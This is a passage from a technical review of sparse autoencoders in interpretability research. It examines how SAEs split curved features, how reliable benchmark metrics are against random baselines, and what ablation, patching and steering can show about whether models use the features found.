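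Shi and colleagues give two reasons to be cautious about interpreting these circles. First, GPT-2 has clean circles but answered only 8 of 49 prompts about days correctly, so a circle doesn't show that a model can calculate with it. Second, other researchers produced a similar circle by compressing twelve correlated one-dimensional features into fewer dimensions, so the circle may be either one two-dimensional feature or several one-dimensional features packed together.

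### How a dictionary cuts up a curve

Suppose a feature can take any position on a circle of radius 1, and an SAE has $N$ latents with evenly spaced directions. If only one latent can be active at a time, the worst reconstruction error is $\sin(\pi/N)$, at points halfway between two latents. Keeping the error below 0.1 takes 32 latents, and keeping it below 0.01 takes 315. If two can be active, four latents at right angles reconstruct the whole circle exactly.

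Training can still favour more than four latents. As with "dog" and "labrador", one latent pointing between two others needs less total activity than the pair, so a fifth latent at 45 degrees would lower the sparsity penalty. Dalili and Mahdavi proved that under this penalty, and with the best possible codes, such extra directions lower the loss even when the existing ones already cover the feature's space. Their proof does not apply to TopK, but a tight limit on active latents had a similar effect in their experiments. When they halved L0 from 64 to 32, the number of TopK latents accounting for most of an artificial 16-dimensional feature rose from about 32 to 647, and reconstruction got worse.

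When each day of the week has its own latent, the code for a day is a single active latent, which doesn't indicate that Tuesday is closer to Wednesday than to Saturday. Only the angles between the latents' directions preserve the days' circular arrangement, and reading the labels one at a time doesn't reveal those angles.

### How Claude counts characters

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, gives both descriptions of a curve. It examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts when to start a new line in text with a fixed line width. The model has to track how many characters the current line contains, compare that count with the width of earlier lines, and determine whether the next word will fit. It receives only tokens, so it has to learn how many characters each token has.

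The model stores the character count along a long twisting curve rather than in one direction, although a linear probe can predict the count very well, with an $R^2$ of 0.985. The curve is formed by the average activations for each count from 1 to 150, and six dimensions capture 95% of the variance among these averages. It is a compromise between a single straight line, which would have to be extremely long to keep 150 counts distinguishable, and a separate dimension for every count, which would be wasteful.

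Ten latents cover this curve, and usually two are active at once. For example, one is active at about 35 to 55 characters and another at about 45 to 65. Together, the ten latents reproduce the curve closely, with slight kinks near each latent's direction. The model also uses the curve. Ablating its subspace had a large effect on the loss only when the next token was a line break, and substituting the average activity for a different character count changed whether the model broke the line.

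The curve makes the comparison with line width easy to explain. A second curve represents the width of the previous line, and certain attention heads rotate one curve relative to the other so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. The match is then strongest when the line is nearly full, and the same rotation works for any width. A description using latents has to list many separate interactions, such as one between "35 to 50 characters so far" and "the previous line had 40 to 60 characters". Gurnee and colleagues call this extra length a complexity tax. But they found the curves by first noticing the families of latents, and they warn that the geometric approach takes a lot of researchers' time and is hard to apply to concepts without an obvious numerical scale.

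### Fragments in other models

The ten latents for character counts are a tidy case. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) looked for similar structure in Llama 3.1 8B, using curves for concepts such as colours, temperatures, days and years. They say an SAE captures a manifold (a curve, surface or similar shape) if a small, fixed group of latents spans the space containing it. An SAE can instead shatter the manifold into regions with separate latents, or dilute it across many overlapping latents.

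One study trained five types of SAE and kept those with an explained variance above 0.85. On average, the SAEs needed far more latents than a manifold had dimensions before the reconstruction of that manifold stopped improving, which points to dilution. To represent calendar years, most SAEs used some latents for the last digit, each active for one year in every ten, and others for the decade. A researcher who found only the latent for years ending in 7 would learn little about how the model represents time.

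This may also explain some of the disagreement between training runs, since different seeds can divide the same circle at different points. To recover the shapes, Bhalla and colleagues grouped latents by whether they tended to be active together or separately. This separated the latents for days, colours and temperatures, while grouping by similarity of direction did not. It also produced an unexpected group for measurement error in scientific writing. They still consider grouping a workaround, because many latents respond to more than one thing, which makes the groups less distinct.

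An SAE could use so many latents on one common curve that it misses other features. In a simulation from *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025), an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features, because nearly all its latents went to one very common curve. This happens when adding latents to the curve keeps reducing the loss more than adding them for rare features would. It may not happen in language models. When Michaud and colleagues varied the strength of an artificial feature as well as its position, their SAEs soon stopped improving with extra latents.

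### A false account or a longer one?

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, distinguishes accounts that describe the wrong mechanism from accounts that describe the right one in a needlessly complicated way. In a small experiment that shows the first kind, a transcoder imitates a network that computes the absolute value of each input entry separately. One input, with 1 in its first three entries and 0 elsewhere, made up 5% of the training data. The transcoder learned a latent for this input that produced all three outputs at once, because one active latent is sparser than three. The outputs are right, but the latent describes the wrong mechanism, because changing the first entry slightly would change all three of its outputs, whereas in the original network it would change only the first.

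Olah suggests that curves may be an example of the second kind, where many separate latents accurately approximate one continuous feature. The ten latents for character counts fit this description. They track the count, and their main drawback is that they make the explanation longer.

The same latents become misleading if a researcher treats each one as an independent concept. Suppose the days of the week lie on a circle of radius 1, with one latent each, and someone tries to change Monday to Tuesday by adding the Tuesday latent at full strength. The resulting vector points halfway between the two days and is 1.8 times as long as the vector for either, so it matches no day. Moving along the circle works better. When Bhalla and colleagues moved activations between the averages for neighbouring values, such as Wednesday and Thursday, the model's predictions changed smoothly.

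Activity left in the reconstruction error is more dangerous, because studying the latents can't reveal it. A researcher who finds no latent for a concept might conclude that the model doesn't represent it, when the representation is in the error. This can happen with dense activity, with unlearned features, and with any rare features that have no latent because the dictionary used so many to divide up a curve.

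### Dictionaries with larger units

Giving the dictionary multidimensional units is an alternative to repairing the fragments afterwards. Dalili and Mahdavi group the latents into blocks and activate only a few blocks per token. Every latent in an active block can take any value, positive or negative, without counting further against the sparsity limit, so spreading a circle over many units has no advantage. Their SAE for GPT-2 has 4,096 blocks of six directions, with 20 blocks active per token. They compared it with TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs that had the same total number of directions and active values.

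| Test on GPT-2 | Subspace SAE | Best ordinary SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Loss score | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| Absorption in families such as weekdays or colours (lower is better) | 23.9% | 46.4% |
| Identifying the family member, such as which weekday | 86.2% | 68.9% |
| Predicting activity from a description | 83.2% | 88.4% |

The absorption comparison somewhat favours the new design, since it scores whole blocks there but only single latents in the other SAEs. Absorption was still much lower in the new design on the first-letter test, which scores single latents in both. In Mistral 7B, one block contained the months in a complete ring. Removing that block's subspace from the activation lowered the probability of a month name from 86% to 41%, while removing a random subspace changed nothing. The lower description score is a real drawback, since a block that covers several related values is harder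 to summarise in a phrase.

*A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (Jerpelea and Ananthram, 2026) reports a stricter test of a similar design, the block-sparse featurizer, on artificial data that mixed 64 straight features with 64 curved ones. The test measured how well the best-matching block reproduced each feature. The average $R^2$ was 0.77, compared with 0.36 for single latents of an ordinary SAE. Grouping the SAE's latents afterwards raised its score to between 0.60 and 0.65. When the features were correlated, the grouped latents scored only between 0.41 and 0.59, while the blocks still scored 0.77.

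Even so, some curves were split between two blocks, although the block size and the number of active blocks suited the data. A new selection rule, which stops overlapping blocks from being active together, raised the share of well-recovered features from 77% to 90%. Getting the block size right is harder. Three-dimensional blocks sometimes merged up to three unrelated straight features, and Jerpelea and Ananthram never managed to train a dictionary that sorted features into blocks of the right size. In two vision models, they found that most features were spread over several blocks.

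Temporal SAEs address a different limitation of ordinary SAEs, which treat every token separately. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe one design that encourages latents to change smoothly through a text, and another that separates what the earlier context predicts from what is new. These designs organise changes across a passage, so they could help represent a topic that persists for many sentences. But a latent with one direction still cannot represent a circle, even if it changes smoothly.

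## Do good scores and plausible labels show that a feature is real?

Researchers have no list of a language model's features to check its SAEs against, so they judge the SAEs by indirect scores. One score measures how well each latent's label predicts when the latent is active. Others measure how well a few latents detect a known concept, or how cleanly editing latents changes the model's answers. Researchers can test these scores by computing them for SAEs that cannot have found the model's features and checking whether the scores drop.

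### How a latent gets its label

A dictionary often has tens of thousands of latents, so a language model usually writes the labels. Korznikov and colleagues used a typical procedure. For each latent, they collected up to 15 texts on which it was most active and asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, for a short description, such as "math expressions". They then assembled 50 texts that activated the latent at varying strengths and 50 random texts that did not. A second instance of GPT-4o-mini used the description to predict which of these 100 texts activated the latent. The score is the share of correct predictions, so random guessing would give about 0.5.

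Lamsiyah and colleagues treat a label as a hypothesis. They consider the evidence for it weak if it comes only from selected examples, and moderate if the label successfully predicts activations on unseen texts. Stronger evidence requires counterexamples and hard negatives, which are texts that seem to fit the label but do not activate the latent.

Selected examples can mislead because they show only the latent's strongest activity. Suppose a latent activates strongly on legal contracts, but 70% of the texts that activate it do so weakly and have nothing to do with law. The top 15 texts are all contracts, so the latent is labeled "legal contracts". If a test uses 50 inactive texts and 50 activating texts drawn from the full range of activation strengths, someone using the label would identify only about 15 of the activating texts. Even with all 50 inactive texts classified correctly, the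 score would be about 0.65. If the test used only strong activations, the score would be close to 1.

A label that is too broad can still score well if the inactive texts in the test are chosen at random. Suppose a latent is active only on texts about dogs, its label is "animals", and the test uses 50 active and 50 inactive texts. If 2 of the random inactive texts mention other animals, the label gives 98 correct predictions out of 100. If the inactive texts are all about cats, horses and birds instead, it gives only 50.

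A latent can also be inactive where its label says it should be active. The "starts with S" latent from the earlier discussion of absorption was inactive on "short". Its top examples could not show this, and random inactive texts would show it only if they happened to include that word. Finding such failures requires collecting texts that contain the concept and then checking whether the latent is active on them. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* makes a related point about whole dictionaries, distinguishing the chance that a concept is present when its latent is active from the chance that the SAE has a latent for an important concept at all. By its count, only 7 of 22 safety-relevant latents from an SAE with a million latents reappeared in some form in one with 34 million.

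Testing a label on equal numbers of active and inactive texts also makes it look better than it is. Suppose a latent is active on one text in a thousand, and its label correctly matches 90% of those texts but wrongly matches 10% of the others. The label scores 0.9 on the balanced test, but in 10,000 ordinary texts it would match 9 of the 10 that activate the latent and 999 that do not.

A low score is also ambiguous, because a clear latent may have a poor description. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, from EleutherAI, therefore proposes tests that need no written description.

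### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues built three baselines by preventing part of an SAE from learning:

- In the frozen decoder, the latents' directions are random and never change. The encoder still learns when each latent should be active.
- In the soft-frozen decoder, the directions can move, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.
- In the frozen encoder, each latent's score comes from a random direction. Training can change only the threshold above which the latent is active and what the latent adds to the reconstruction.

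They trained these baselines and ordinary SAEs on 500 million tokens of web text, using two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one of Llama-3-8B. The dictionaries had 73,728 latents for Gemma and 131,072 for Llama.

Besides label scores and explained variance, researchers have used two other tests. Sparse probing picks the latent that best separates texts with a concept, such as a profession or a sentiment, from texts without it, then trains a classifier on that latent alone. Guessing would score 0.5. RAVEL, a causal editing test, checks whether editing latents can change one fact about something without changing others. Researchers replace some of the latent values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo", using a trained mask to choose which ones. Ideally, the model's output then places Paris in Japan but still gives French as its language. The score averages how well the edit changes the chosen attribute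 and how well it preserves the others.

In the main interpretability comparison, the baselines score 0.87 and trained SAEs score 0.90. The other results below are for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma, with an L0 of 160.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
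| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues say that the baselines match trained SAEs, but this summary uses the best baseline for each metric. The 0.79 for explained variance and the 0.73 for editing come from the soft-frozen decoder, while the 0.69 for probing comes from the frozen decoder. No single baseline does well on everything, and the frozen encoder is much worse on interpretability, with only about 30% of its latents scoring above 0.7.

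Many of the gaps are small but statistically significant. Korznikov and colleagues trained each SAE three times and made 30 comparisons per metric across models and layers. The trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons for explained variance, in 21 for one-latent probing and in 20 for editing.

Some of the close results on editing are weak evidence either way, because even the trained SAEs barely did better than an edit that changes nothing. On the later Gemma layer and on Llama, trained SAEs scored between 0.51 and 0.53, and the baselines between 0.48 and 0.52. An edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5, since it would fail completely at changing the chosen attribute and succeed completely at preserving the others.

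The probing result is easier to explain because, among 73,728 latents, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance, and a researcher can choose the best one.

### Do the baselines show that SAEs learn nothing?

Korznikov and colleagues rightly present their results as a criticism of the metrics rather than a verdict on SAEs. If an SAE with random directions scores 0.69 on probing, a trained SAE's score of 0.72 is poor evidence that it has the right directions, though it may still have them.

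Label scores and probing can't show whether a latent's direction is meaningful, because they depend only on when the latent is active. When the decoder is frozen, the encoder is still trained, and it may have learned to detect French text even though the latent's direction has nothing to do with French. A good probing score could therefore reflect real learning by the encoder.

The soft-frozen decoder can learn even more. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the probability of any latent starting within a cosine of 0.8 of a given feature is below $10^{-315}$, so this baseline almost certainly cannot match an arbitrary feature's direction. But it can get a good part of the way. Let $r$ be a latent's random starting direction and $f$ a feature's direction at right angles to it. Then

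$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,f$$

satisfies the constraint, and its cosine with the feature is 0.6. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. With the limit raised to 0.95, the latent could still reach 0.31. At that setting, the editing score was 0.68 and explained variance was 0.69.

The editing score seems to depend on training the directions. On layer 12, it was 0.55 when the directions were fixed and 0.73 when they could move within the limit. The soft-frozen result therefore shows that an SAE can do well on this test with directions that are far from exact, but it doesn't show that random directions are good enough.

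Korznikov and colleagues chose the 0.8 limit because a JumpReLU SAE in ordinary training already explained 80% of the variance after 5% of the steps, while most of its directions were still close to where they started. By the end of training, it explained 86%. They suspect that SAEs improve mostly through small adjustments to random directions, which they call lazy training. However, the directions may keep improving after reconstruction has stopped improving. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu trained SAEs on a small transformer that does modular arithmetic. Reconstruction levelled off by epoch 20, but agreement between the directions from different seeds kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs, to 2.44 times the level for random dictionaries.

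A more demanding test can distinguish random directions from learned ones. Shi and colleagues report that the frozen decoder does worse than trained dictionaries on the task Makelov, Lange and Nanda used. The task is to change which name GPT-2 gives as the recipient of a drink by editing a few latents.

### SAEs trained on untrained models

Another way to remove the features is to leave the SAE alone and randomise the language model. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, did this with Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained TopK SAEs on five versions of each model:

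- the ordinary trained model;
- a model with every weight replaced by random values of the same average and spread;
- the same, but with the trained token embeddings kept;
- the model as it was before training began;
- a control, in which the trained model receives a new random vector every time a token occurs, so that no token has a consistent representation.

Llama 3.1 70B then wrote and tested labels for 100 latents per SAE. In the main test, called fuzzing, some tokens in a text are marked, and Llama uses the label to predict whether they are the tokens that activated the latent. For the largest model, scores for the randomised versions overlapped with those for the trained one, while the control scored close to chance. The gap between the trained and randomised versions was clearer in the smallest models.

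A random model can give good label scores because it still carries information about its input. If the input is a sparse sum, $x = Dz$, and a layer multiplies it by a random matrix $W$, the output is

$$Wx = (WD)z,$$

which is a sparse sum with the same codes and different directions. In particular, every token keeps a consistent direction, so an SAE can learn a latent for the word "file" from a model that has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues also found that a small random network made word vectors easier to reconstruct sparsely. They leave open whether random models mainly preserve sparse structure or create it.

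To measure how specific latents are to single tokens, they used entropy. If $p_t$ is the share of a latent's activity that falls on token $t$, its entropy is

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t.$$

A latent active only on "file" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one active equally on eight different tokens has 3 bits. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract concepts. In the randomised models, it tended to be lower and did not rise this way. Entropy alone does not measure abstraction, because it was also consistently high in the control, whose latents were hard to label.

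These results fit objections raised in *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, an online discussion of an early version of the paper. One commenter blamed the evaluation method and offered to bet that latents from random models are much worse on inspection. Another pointed out that single-token latents are the easiest to label, and that all three latents shown from random models were of this kind. Anthropic's researchers had run this control on their one-layer model in 2023. With random weights, they found many single-token latents and could not make sense of most of the others.

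There is little disagreement here, because Heap and colleagues claim only that an average label score does not show that SAEs learn something extra from trained models. A dictionary made entirely of single-token latents could have an excellent average. Other scores can better distinguish trained models from random ones. For example, most of the latents that were stable across seeds in GPT-2 disappeared when the model's weights were random. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compared trained SAEs for an image model with an untrained SAE. Some interpretability scores were much lower for the untrained SAE, one was nearly the same, and one was higher.

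### How reliable is the standard benchmark?

Researchers who propose a new SAE design usually compare it with older ones on SAEBench, a collection of tests that includes label scores, sparse probing and RAVEL. In May 2026, Chanin audited six SAEBench metrics. He scored the same SAE five times with different random seeds, compared scores with true quality on SynthSAEBench's artificial data, and tracked scores while SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B.

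The repeated runs show how large a difference has to be before it means anything. Let $s$ be the standard deviation of a metric over the five runs. The difference between two SAEs, each scored once, then has a standard deviation of $s\sqrt{2}$. Because five runs give only a rough estimate of $s$, a 95% test multiplies this by 2.78 instead of the usual 1.96:

$$\lvert\Delta\rvert^* = 2.78 \times \sqrt{2} \times s \approx 3.93\,s.$$

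For label scores, $s$ was 0.004, so the minimum reliable difference is $3.93 \times 0.004 \approx 0.016$. If one SAE scores 0.84 and another 0.85, the difference could easily be noise.

That figure is for 1,000 latents. When Chanin scored 200 latents on a smaller Gemma Scope SAE, the standard deviation was about 0.010, which would give a threshold of roughly 0.04. Korznikov and colleagues also scored 200 latents, in a single run, so the difference between their scores of 0.87 and 0.90 may be noise as well. It doesn't establish that the trained SAE is better or that the two are equal.

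| Metric | Average score | Minimum reliable difference | Correlation with true direction match | During training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, five latents | 0.85 | 0.012 | 0.48 to 0.87, depending on the task and number of latents | Rises |
| RAVEL | 0.71 | 0.004 | Not testable | Rises |
| Label score | 0.84 | 0.016 | Not testable | Rises |
| TPP, 10 latents | 0.03 | 0.039 | −0.03 | Rises slightly |
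| TPP, 500 latents | 0.35 | 0.039 | 0.60 | Falls |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.17 | 0.031 | 0.65 | Falls for two of four SAEs |
| SCR, 500 latents | 0.35 | 0.086 | −0.64 | Falls |

The correlations compare the metric's ranking of 35 SAEs with how well their directions match the true ones. Label scores and RAVEL can't be tested this way because artificial features have no meaning to describe and don't come from a language model.

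The minimum difference accounts for noise in scoring but not for random variation between training runs. Chanin trained four similar Matryoshka SAEs three times each. Only 7 of 34 metrics reliably distinguished the four variants, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several others, including one-latent sparse probing, a different variant scored best for each of the three training seeds. The most reliable metric apart from reconstruction was sae-probes, a version of sparse probing that uses 113 tasks instead of five.

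### Why two of the metrics fail

Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP) tests whether an SAE keeps related concepts apart. For example, researchers train a probe for each of four professions and find the $N$ latents whose removal lowers one probe's accuracy the most. The score is that probe's drop in accuracy minus the average drop for the other three.

Removing 10 latents, the usual setting, does so little damage that the minimum reliable difference is larger than the score itself. The score also had almost no correlation with true quality. It correlated with quality more strongly when the task involved features too rare for the dictionary to include, although a good metric should show no relationship there. Chanin suspects that the score reflects some kind of mixing between features. With 50 or more latents, the score fell during training for every SAE in the main comparison.

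Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR) starts with a biased probe. Researchers might train it to recognise a profession from texts in which everyone in that profession is a man and everyone else is a woman, so the probe can rely on gender. They then remove the $N$ latents most associated with gender and measure how much of the lost accuracy the probe regains on balanced texts.

Chanin tested SCR on a perfect SAE, whose latents had the true feature directions and exactly the right activity. With 10 latents removed, the perfect SAE scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. With 50 or more removed, better SAEs tended to score worse. SCR's correlation with true quality ranged from −0.10 to 0.90 when Chanin changed how often the artificial features occur or how much their strengths vary.

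The trouble at high settings probably arises because both tests remove a fixed number of latents. If an SAE represents gender with two latents, removing 500 also deletes a lot of information unrelated to gender. An SAE that spreads gender over hundreds of latents may lose less of this other information. An SAE can therefore score worse for concentrating a concept in a few latents, which is what it is supposed to do.

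### What a high score rules out

Chanin also scored two deliberately broken versions of a Gemma Scope SAE. One has the original encoder, but the directions are shuffled among its latents. The other has random weights throughout and about the same L0 as the original.

| Metric | Original | Shuffled directions | Fully random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, five latents | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| Sae-probes | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
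| Label score | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| RAVEL | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| TPP, 10 latents | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

An SAE that scores well above the random SAE in the last column has learned something. The random SAE is the right baseline because it can have a label score of 0.69 when guessing would give 0.5. A high label score is also direct evidence for the label, at least on the kinds of text in the test, and a high probing score shows that a few latents are enough to detect the concept.

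Neither score measures a latent's direction, as the second column shows. A researcher who steers a model with a latent because its label scored well relies on a direction that the score did not test. RAVEL does test directions, but the soft-frozen decoder shows that inaccurate directions can still score well. None of these scores shows whether a latent reflects something the model learned or only a pattern in the text, because an SAE can find some of the same patterns in a model with random weights.

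Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three frozen baselines alongside any new SAE design, on the same data, and reporting the gap between the SAE and the baselines on each metric over several seeds. A large, repeatable gap would be better evidence of learning than a high score alone. But a latent with an accurate label and direction might still describe information that the model stores but never uses.

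## Does the model use the features that are found?

An SAE learns whatever helps to rebuild activations, and activations hold a lot of information that later layers don't use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give an example from GPT-2 small. Each of its MLP layers has 3,072 neurons, but the matrix that follows compresses them to 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of neuron activity cannot affect the layer's output. Activity in those dimensions can still differ between French and English text, so an SAE trained on the neurons could learn a latent that reliably detects French but has no effect on the model's output.

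Every direction in the residual stream can affect at least one later component, but a particular decision may depend on only part of the stream. In the task described earlier, where GPT-2 must predict that John gave the drink to Mary, three attention heads are mainly responsible for picking out "Mary". Which name they attend to depends on 192 of the residual stream's 768 dimensions. A latent outside those 192 dimensions could matter for other texts but have no effect here.

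### Ablation, steering and patching

Researchers test whether the model uses a latent by changing the latent's value while the model is running and observing the output. Ablation tests whether the latent is necessary for the output, and steering tests whether the latent's direction can push the output towards a concept. Patching copies in the latent's value from a run on another input to test whether the latent carries the difference between the two inputs.

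Researchers can also patch a whole component. For example, they can run a model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", store one layer's activation, and insert it while the model processes "The Colosseum is in". If the model then outputs "Paris" instead of "Rome", that layer seems to matter for recalling where a landmark is.

### Why the reconstruction error has to stay

As explained earlier, an edit that changes the code from $z$ to $z'$ should keep the reconstruction error:

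$$h' = h + D(z' - z).$$

Dropping the error can mislead. Suppose an SAE represents the activation $(2, 1)$ with a single "praise" latent, whose direction is $(1, 0)$ and whose value is 2. The reconstruction is $(2, 0)$ and the error is $(0, 1)$. Suppose also that later layers add the activation's two components and classify the review as positive if the total is above 0.5.

| Edit | Activation | Total | Verdict |
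|---|---|---|---|
| None | $(2, 1)$ | 3 | Positive |
| Remove the latent, keep the error | $(0, 1)$ | 1 | Positive |
| Remove the latent, drop the error | $(0, 0)$ | 0 | Not positive |
| Leave the latent alone, drop the error | $(2, 0)$ | 2 | Positive |

The latent contributes 2, and the verdict stays the same without it. A researcher who drops the error would wrongly conclude that the latent contributes 3 and that the verdict depends on it. The last row is a useful check because an edit that changes no latent should not change the model's output at all.

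In part of *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) avoid the confusion differently, by comparing two reconstructions that both omit the error, one that includes the latent and one that doesn't. In the example, this gives the right contribution, 2, but the verdict still changes because the error is already missing before the latent is removed.

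An edited activation can still be unnatural when the reconstruction error is kept. Lamsiyah and colleagues warn that large values, or latents that never normally occur together, can put the model into a state that no text would produce. They suggest comparing the edit with a random one of the same size, and using replacement values that occur on real inputs.

### A patch can open a new route

In the sentiment example near the beginning, an edit worked by changing a number that is normally zero. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion. Their example is a network that copies its input. For an input $x$, it computes the hidden activation $(x, 0, x)$ and outputs twice the second number plus the third, so the output is $x$. The three numbers have the same roles as in the sentiment example. The first is disconnected from the output, the second is dormant, meaning that it never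 varies, and the third carries the signal.

Now run the network on 1, which gives $(1, 0, 1)$, and patch in a value from a run on 5, which gives $(5, 0, 5)$. The patch copies only the component along $v = (0.71, 0.71, 0)$, a direction that combines the disconnected and dormant numbers. The two activations differ by $(4, 0, 4)$, which has a component of 2.83 along $v$, so the patched activation is

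$$(1, 0, 1) + 2.83 \times (0.71, 0.71, 0) = (3, 2, 1).$$

The output is $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$, the same as if the patch had replaced the input, but the third number is still 1. Copying only the first number would not have changed the output, and neither would copying only the second, which is zero in both runs.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2. They used distributed alignment search, which looks for the direction that best produces the intended change in output when patched. They patched between sentences that list the two names in opposite orders. Patching one direction in the neurons of a single MLP layer reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%, measured in log-odds. When they removed the part of the direction that cannot affect later layers, the reduction fell to 13.5%. Patching all the neurons in the layer slightly increased the preference for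 the correct name. They found a more effective direction after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers.

### The reply, and when the illusion can be excluded

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the effects Makelov et al. call an illusion are ordinary results of how networks spread information over many neurons. Activations on natural inputs vary along directions that don't affect later layers, so a good direction will often have a component that doesn't affect them either.

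They show this with the copying network. The third number carries the signal, so its direction, $(0, 0, 1)$, should pass any fair test. But it overlaps with $(0, -1, 2)$, a change that has no effect on the output. Removing the part that cannot affect the output leaves $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, and patching along this vector gives 1.8 instead of 5. The same calculation gives 2.6 for the misleading direction, so the correct direction fails the test by a wider margin.

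In their experiments, Makelov and colleagues rescaled the shortened direction to length one, which makes both directions give 5. With or without rescaling, the test cannot separate the two directions in a network with a single output. Makelov and colleagues also concede that the distinction is artificial in this network, because rotating the axes makes the misleading direction look like the natural one.

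Wu and colleagues also consider the GPT-2 evidence weak. The patch made the model choose the other name in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued that the effect is large for one component. GPT-2 typically favours the correct name by about 33 to 1, and a 46.7% reduction in log-odds lowers this to about 6 to 1, so three components with effects this large would together change the answer.

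The result for the whole layer seems to me the strongest evidence that the model doesn't normally use the MLP direction. If the layer normally carried the names' order, patching all of it should weaken the correct answer. The layer could still carry the order if two parts had opposite effects that cancelled out, but Makelov and colleagues think this is unlikely to happen often.

Makelov and colleagues also give an example where they could rule out the illusion. They searched the residual stream after the same layer and found a direction along which patching reduced the preference for the correct name by 140.7%, so the model now usually preferred the wrong name. The reduction was still 127.5% after they removed the part of the direction that the three name-choosing heads cannot read, and patching the whole residual stream gave a reduction of 123.6%. The direction also had a cosine of 0.78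 with the one those heads are most sensitive to, and it clearly separated the two name orders on unedited sentences. Makelov and colleagues therefore recommend searching in the residual stream, which carries everything earlier layers have computed at a position, so no signal can bypass the patch there.

An ordinary SAE should be less prone to this problem than a method that searches for directions that change the output, because a dormant direction doesn't help reconstruct activations that don't vary along it. In the copying network, every activation is a multiple of $(1, 0, 1)$, so an SAE would learn that direction. Patching along it gives $(5, 0, 5)$, the network's own activation for an input of 5. The problem can still occur when researchers choose a combination of latents by how well it changes the answer.

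### When ablation hides a used latent

Ablation can also make a component look unimportant when the model relies on it. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers ablated one attention layer during factual recall, another attention layer compensated by increasing its effect. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) extends this result to ordinary training text and to single attention heads, where the compensation is imperfect and noisy.

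Suppose head A normally adds 3 to the score of the right answer, and a later head B makes up 80% of any shortfall from A. B normally adds nothing. If a researcher removes A, B adds 2.4, so the score falls by only 0.6, a fifth of A's contribution. Removing B alone changes nothing. To see A's full contribution, the researcher has to hold B's output at its normal value while removing A, or remove both.

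*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) raises a further problem with deletion, which tests only one change in A's output and so cannot show whether B is a backup that switches on only when A fails or always responds in proportion to its input. Weakening A from 3 to 2 would help to distinguish these, because a proportional B would add 0.8, while a backup would probably add nothing. A proportional B is part of the model's normal computation, since A's output also varies from text to text.

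Most of this evidence comes from attention heads and layers, and *The Hydra Effect* leaves open whether features behave the same way. Feature splitting is a simpler source of redundancy among SAE latents. If three latents share a concept, removing one may have little effect because the other two remain. The model may therefore still use a latent that seems unnecessary when removed on its own.

### Do interpretable SAEs steer better?

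In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether good labels predict successful steering. They trained 90 SAEs across three language models, five SAE designs and six levels of sparsity, with L0 from about 50 to 820. They gave each SAE a label score based on 1,000 latents, then steered with 100 of those.

For each latent, the model answered ten instructions under steering. Five were used to choose the best of six steering strengths, and the other five to compute the score. A language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for how well it expressed the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer rated 0 on any of them scores 0.

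Wang and colleagues compared the two rankings using Kendall's $\tau$, which is roughly the share of SAE pairs that both scores rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. It was 0.298, so the SAE with better labels was also better for steering in about 65% of pairs. The relationship was strongest in the sparsest SAEs ($\tau = 0.54$), and there was no clear relationship at an L0 of 160 or more.

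Many latents barely affect the output, so Wang and colleagues also tried choosing latents with larger effects. Their method amplifies one latent, measures how much the log-probability of the model's top next token changes, and favours latents that change it most in either direction. An older method favours latents that promote the tokens associated with them.

| Average steering score (maximum 2) | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
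|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Older method | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Change in confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

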